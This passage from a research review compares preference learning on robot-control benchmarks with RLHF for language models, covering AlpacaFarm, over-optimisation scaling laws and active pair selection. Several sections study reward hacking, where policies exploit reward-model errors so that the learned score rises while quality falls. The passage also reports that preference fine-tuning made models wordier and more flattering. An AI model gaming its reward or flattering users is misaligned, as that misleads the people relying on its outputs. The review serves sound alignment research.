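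The average also leaves out a dataset on which people had the advantage. For the hopper's medium-replay recordings, Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels were ineffective with all the methods they compared, even in large numbers. They therefore used human labels for this dataset in their main results, where VOTP scored 91.1. *Uni-RLHF* also reports a higher score for crowd labels than for scripted labels on this dataset, 87.1 to 70.1, with IQL and the simple network. A hopper that lunges forwards may collect a lot of reward within a clip and fall just after it ends. If people took the coming fall into account and the scripted labels did not reflect it, this would support the view that scripted labels are short-sighted.

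### Rankings of methods with human labels

Luu and colleagues did not run the competing methods on the human labels in this table, so the table doesn't show whether VOTP would keep its lead with those labels. They did compare methods with a human teacher on a real robot arm, using five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. Across the two tasks, VOTP succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts and P-IQL, which learns from the labelled pairs alone, succeeded in 10. VOTP also beat P-IQL with scripted labels in simulation, but the difference of five successes on the robot could easily be due to chance.

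*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses existing human labels to rank its own method against DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model, and LiRE, which arranges clips into ranked lists.

| Task | DPPO | LiRE | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human recordings | 76.3 ± 14.4 | 4.5 ± 1.8 | 70.2 ± 9.8 |
| Pen, cloned recordings | 75.1 ± 7.7 | 14.4 ± 8.2 | 89.0 ± 10.1 |
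| Button Press, success % | 50.4 ± 9.6 | 70.0 ± 8.8 | 71.2 ± 9.5 |

With scripted labels on the DeepMind Control Suite, the paper's method has the highest average in each of the four groups of tasks, and LiRE beats DPPO in three of them. With human labels, LiRE is ahead on the Meta-World button task but far behind on the pen task. The paper attributes the pen result to LiRE's need for clips that appear in several comparisons, which a fixed set of pairs may not provide. No task in the paper has both human and scripted labels, so the change in ranking could come from the tasks, the format of the data or the teachers.

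## What carries over to language models

Learning from comparisons is best known today as a way to train chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The teacher reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. RLHF researchers also use programs in place of people. They have trained a set of methods on both human and program labels and compared the resulting rankings, which control research has mostly not done.

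### How RLHF works

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Engineers then use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate example answers to instructions. It learns from comparisons only after these two stages.

For each instruction, or *prompt*, the model writes two answers and an annotator chooses between them. The reward model is a second language model that outputs one number for a whole answer. It learns from the labels through the Bradley-Terry loss. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO, then changes the policy $\pi$ to maximise

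$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how much the policy differs from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the policy's answers are typically 20 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, the divergence is about ln 20 ≈ 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the score by about 0.3.

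Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model, much as CPL does for the robot arm. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in this way. Their set-up differs from a typical PEBBLE run in almost every respect:

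| | PEBBLE on the walker | PPO in *AlpacaFarm* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | random weights | pretrained, then fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers |
| Query | two 50-step clips from any point in an episode | two complete answers to one prompt |
| Labels | up to 1,400, in ten sessions during training | 10,000, all before reinforcement learning |
| Drift from the starting policy | free | penalised |
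| Tasks | one | thousands of different prompts |
| Score | true reward | share of answers preferred to a reference model's |

### A policy that can already do the task

PEBBLE has to explore before a teacher has anything useful to compare, but a fine-tuned language model already writes readable and varied answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the raw pretrained model's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, 7% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 44%, and PPO with human labels raised it to 55%. Nearly four fifths of the improvement therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, before any comparisons. The gains from exploration and from SDP's training on random movement have no counterpart in language models.

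REED's gains from unlabelled recordings are also unlikely to transfer in full. A reward model for text usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so the baseline already benefits from far more unlabelled data than REED uses.

Language models, like the agents in the offline experiments, can score well without any reward. A win rate of 55% therefore means little unless the reader also knows that the model reached 44% without any comparisons.

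### Complete answers and labels collected in advance

Two answers to the same prompt start from the same situation and are both complete, so summed reward and regret predict the same preferences between them if no conversation follows. The dispute over which rule people use therefore matters less for single answers than for clips cut from the middle of an episode. It matters again in longer conversations, where one reply may prepare for the next one better than another does.

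Results that depend on the use of clips, such as those for B-Pref's Myopic teacher and SURF's cropping, are also weaker evidence about language models. Cropping an answer, for example, could remove its conclusion. However, a label on a long answer gives even less information than a label on a clip about which part was good.

PEBBLE relabels stored experience because its critic keeps learning from old steps, whose rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. The standard RLHF procedure doesn't have this problem. In *AlpacaFarm*, the reward model is finished before reinforcement learning begins, and PPO learns from newly generated answers. Updating the reward model during training doesn't necessarily create the problem either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind algorithm that updates both the language model and the reward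 model after every 64 prompts, and scores new answers with the latest reward model. Relabelling would matter only if a language model learned repeatedly from stored answers with their old scores.

In control tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that asking for preference labels throughout training helped. This result becomes more important for language models because the usual RLHF procedure collects its labels in advance. Asghari and colleagues note that collecting labels from periodically updated policies is known to improve RLHF, and that updating them more often helps further.

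### Staying close to the start, on many prompts

An untrained walker has no behaviour worth preserving, so PEBBLE lets its policy change freely. Offline control algorithms are closer to RLHF. TD3+BC, for example, penalises drift from the recorded behaviour, much as RLHF penalises drift from the starting language model. With TD3+BC, two reward models ranked in one order with scripted labels and in the opposite order with crowd labels. That result is more relevant to language models than most of the online results, although the recorded behaviour may be poor, whereas the starting language model is usually competent.

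Results obtained by tuning each task separately, as B-Pref does, carry over less well to language models, which receive too many different prompts for anyone to choose a learning rate for each. A language model's reward model must also score answers to prompts for which it has no labels, whereas the walker's reward model only has to score one body doing one task. But a good average can still hide failures on particular tasks, as it does on Meta-World.

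Finally, written answers have no true reward, so researchers cannot compute a normalised return or look up which of two answers is better. They often substitute a large reward model trained on human preferences. Asghari and colleagues use one built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both to label the training pairs and to compute the final win-rate. B-Pref also uses the same reward for labelling and evaluation, but a reward model adds uncertainty because it only approximates human preferences.

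### Ranking methods with simulated and human annotators

Dubois and colleagues designed *AlpacaFarm* to test whether that substitution is safe for comparing methods. They built 13 simulated annotators by giving several commercial language models, including GPT-4, different instructions and examples. During training they also reversed 25% of the labels at random, which corresponds to B-Pref's Mistake teacher with $\epsilon = 0.25$. For the human labels, they selected the 16 of 34 crowd workers who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions.

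They then trained each method on simulated labels and scored it using the simulated annotators without the added reversals. Separately, they trained each method on human labels and had people score it. The table shows the percentage of answers preferred to Davinci003's. *Best-of-1,024* writes 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Expert iteration* fine-tunes the model on answers selected this way, and *Binary FeedME* fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each pair. The two supervised models did not learn from comparisons.

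| Method | Simulated labels and scores | Human labels and scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. That figure includes a raw pretrained model and finished models such as GPT-4, all of which are easy to rank and were not trained on the experiment's labels. Without them the correlation is 0.94, the same value the six rows above give. The rankings in those rows differ only in the order of the two supervised models.

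The four methods that learn from comparisons rank in the same order with simulated and human labels, a match that two random orderings would produce one time in 24. This is encouraging but not conclusive. The choice of 805 test prompts alone gives each win-rate a standard error of almost two points, so with human labels, PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-1,024 is slightly smaller than its 95% margin of error. Two other methods were never tried on human labels because they did badly in simulation, so the experiment could not show whether the simulation had wrongly rejected a good method.

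### Why a better annotator made a worse simulation

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but its labels gave misleading results about the methods. With human labels, the win-rate rose and then fell as PPO or best-of-*n* pushed the reward model's score higher. With GPT-4's labels, the win-rate did not fall anywhere in the range tested, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO.

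GPT-4's answers were too consistent to stand in for human annotations. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for simulated annotators with added noise. The noisy annotators reproduced the fall in output quality seen with human feedback when a model is optimized too far against the learned reward. Noise also mattered on the control benchmarks, where the ranking of PEBBLE and its successors changed when the scripted teacher made mistakes.

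A simulation can rank methods correctly even when the models trained in it are of little use. The noisy simulated labels were best for comparing methods, but when people judged the results, PPO trained on those labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the supervised model it started from. PPO trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in the same overall order as the real ones, but their individual judgements matched the real participants' answers much less well than those participants matched their own repeated answers. The simulated participants also chose different topics and had a stronger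 bias towards certain positions on the screen.

Both halves of *PRISM-X* used the same four models, and the fine-tuned ones had been trained on human ratings. The study therefore tests how well simulated people evaluate models, not how well their feedback works for training. It supports using them to rank trained models that differ clearly, but it does not repeat *AlpacaFarm*'s test of training methods.

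People and simulators can also agree because they share a weakness. In *AlpacaFarm*, both preferred longer answers, and PPO more than doubled the length of the model's answers. In *PRISM-X*, preference fine-tuning made models wordier and more likely to flatter the user and seek a personal relationship. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the long-term effects may be harmful.

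### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

The fall in win-rate is an example of *over-optimisation*, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, so the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with the language-model version of an oracle teacher. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human labels, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored those policies with the gold model.

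Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n* and for reinforcement learning, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later damage, and each method has its own values. In an invented example where best-of-*n* has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, falls to 0.8 at $d = 4$ and reaches zero, the starting model's level, at $d = 5$. The divergence for best-of-*n* is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak occurs when choosing among about 1,400 answers.

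Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 answers and confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels raised gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the reward model but didn't over-optimise more.

The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so in this set-up it did no more than early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their settings.

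### What later work confirmed and revised

*AlpacaFarm* provides evidence that the rise and fall also occurs with human labels and human judges. It occurs without a separate reward model too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. A simple quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape.

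Christiano and colleagues found that fresh labels help in control tasks. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They argue that $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ above the average. Few of the compared answers are relevant to any one prompt, so they include a factor $p$ for the share that is. With a limit of $K$ on the divergence, the gain over the starting model is at most

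$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

One test of the dependence on $M$ used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached by best-of-*n* grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. For that model, $\ln M$ fit almost as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better for the two larger ones.

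A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula also implies that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If the policy drifts further than the labels support, the extra optimisation mostly exploits errors.

The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, as B-Pref's Stoc teacher does with $\beta = 1$. This changed about a third of the labels. The researchers haven't tested the rule with human preferences, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

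### Accurate reward models that train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported a more basic problem with choosing reward models by their accuracy. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others first wrote out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, provided the labels and scored the final policies.

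The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every model size. But when the judges were used to train policies with an online version of DPO, the verdict-only judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the trained reasoning judge matched 83% of the gold labels, and its untrained counterpart matched 60%. The trained judge's policy reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy was at 542. The verdict-only judge's policy peaked at 961.

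Raychev and colleagues don't attribute the difference to reasoning itself, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The ranking depends on one gold judge, and a smaller check with another was inconclusive. Still, the result gives a concrete reason to doubt held-out accuracy as a way to choose a reward model's settings, for text or for a walker. Accuracy on stored pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on the pairs that a changing policy will produce.

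The model used for scoring can fail too. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained small language models to be harmless, using a weak reward model both to label pairs and to compute win-rates. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model while their accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by more than ten points.

### Choosing which answers to compare

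On the quadruped, asking the teacher about pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced better agents than asking about random pairs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) was an early attempt to apply this idea to text, using a simulated annotator. The 2026 experiments show that choosing uncertain pairs doesn't reliably reduce the number of labels needed for language models.

Oh and colleagues compared choosing answer pairs at random with a method that first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Across models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the method had no consistent advantage, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suspect that a pretrained model's own answers are already informative enough for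 a random sample to work well.

Active choice did have one benefit, which was to better preserve accuracy on the standard tests. With a 2-billion-parameter model, random choice reduced that accuracy by an average of 10 to 12 points (standard deviation 14 to 16) because some runs collapsed, while active choice kept the average change below half a point. The differences were much smaller with the stronger models.

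*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more selection rules. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a rule chose two, and another language model judged them. The table shows the improvement over a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, first for a policy trained with DPO on the selected pairs (average of four benchmarks), then for a reward model trained on the same pairs.

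| Pair selected | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that may be the best, one that may be the worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random, and a reward model that was no better. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap produced a better policy and a better reward model than random choice. With the two gap-based rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones.

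More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as a judge to estimate human preference. DRTS also saves only labels. The 30 models still have to write their answers, and in the experiments all the judge's scores were computed in advance.

The contrast with the quadruped may be partly because DPO trains the policy on the chosen answers themselves. If both answers are equally good, the policy is trained to favour one for little reason. In PEBBLE, a query about two similar clips only refines the reward model, and the agent finds better behaviour on its own. This doesn't explain why Oh and colleagues saw no benefit, since they also selected pairs with large gaps. But their pairs came from a single policy, whose answers probably differ much less in quality than answers from 30 models.

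Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in labels. Their algorithm, which chooses pairs using estimates of its reward model's uncertainty, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. This reduction can't be credited to the choice of pairs alone, because the two methods also differed in other ways. Ordinary RLHF collected all its labels from the starting model and then trained the policy, while the new algorithm updated continuously. The new algorithm also added a small positive constant to each training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues predict that their algorithm with a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion, but this is an extrapolation, since nobody trained the baseline on that many.

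Even a true tenfold saving in labels may be only a modest gain in quality. If performance followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels, that term would be only about 10% smaller at 20,000 labels than at 200,000. A small improvement appears to save more labels when the curve is flatter, a problem that already affected REED's claim on the walker.

Some recent evidence favors active choice. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that many earlier methods borrowed criteria unsuited to comparisons, and reports that its own algorithms learn from fewer labels on real preference datasets.

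### Labels without annotators

Whether a program can replace a human labeller matters less if a program will do the labelling anyway. Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on pairs of answers that a language model had judged. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's was better, without having a model judge them.

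Cost is an obvious reason to replace human annotators with a model judge. In *AlpacaFarm*, a thousand human labels cost about $300 and a thousand simulated ones $6. At these prices, halving the number of labels saves little money unless the answers need an expert's judgement. If the judge was trained on human preferences, they still influence the labels indirectly, but the labels contain the judge's mistakes instead of the annotator's.

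Language models can learn some tasks without comparisons, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. This resembles training on Meta-World's success test more than learning from preferences. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges this way, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the gold label. They studied creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. Preference learning is therefore left with the tasks that are hardest to score, which a benchmark with a known reward represents least well.

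### A cheap test or a different problem

Supporters of control benchmarks can argue that, because the benchmarks share their mathematics with RLHF, a method that fails on a simple, known reward is suspect in any setting. The simulator's score is also exact, while a gold reward model may favor long or flattering answers.

Researchers interested in language models can often test on a small one directly, so low cost is a weaker argument for using these benchmarks than it used to be. At *AlpacaFarm*'s prices, 10,000 simulated labels cost $60, and most of its training runs took less than two hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

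The argument for treating RLHF as a different problem is that some results changed with the setting. With language models, exploration and relabelling lose their purpose, and uncertain queries stop helping. Dubois and colleagues also found that some methods that had worked on simpler tasks did worse than PPO at following instructions, and concluded that researchers need to test such algorithms in a realistic setting. None of these studies ran the same methods on both a simulated robot and a language model, so nobody has measured how well a ranking on the walker predicts one on text.

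The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of result. Types of failure have carried over well. In both settings, policies exploit reward models, label errors can change which method looks best, and a few collapsed runs can dominate an average. The precautions against these failures have carried over too: using a judge that didn't provide the training labels, including realistic noise, repeating the runs, and reporting what the policy could do before it saw any labels.

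Label counts don't carry over to language models. PEBBLE and its successors train a walker with 50 to 1,400 labels, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels. The size of an improvement doesn't carry over either, because it depends on what the baseline lacks.
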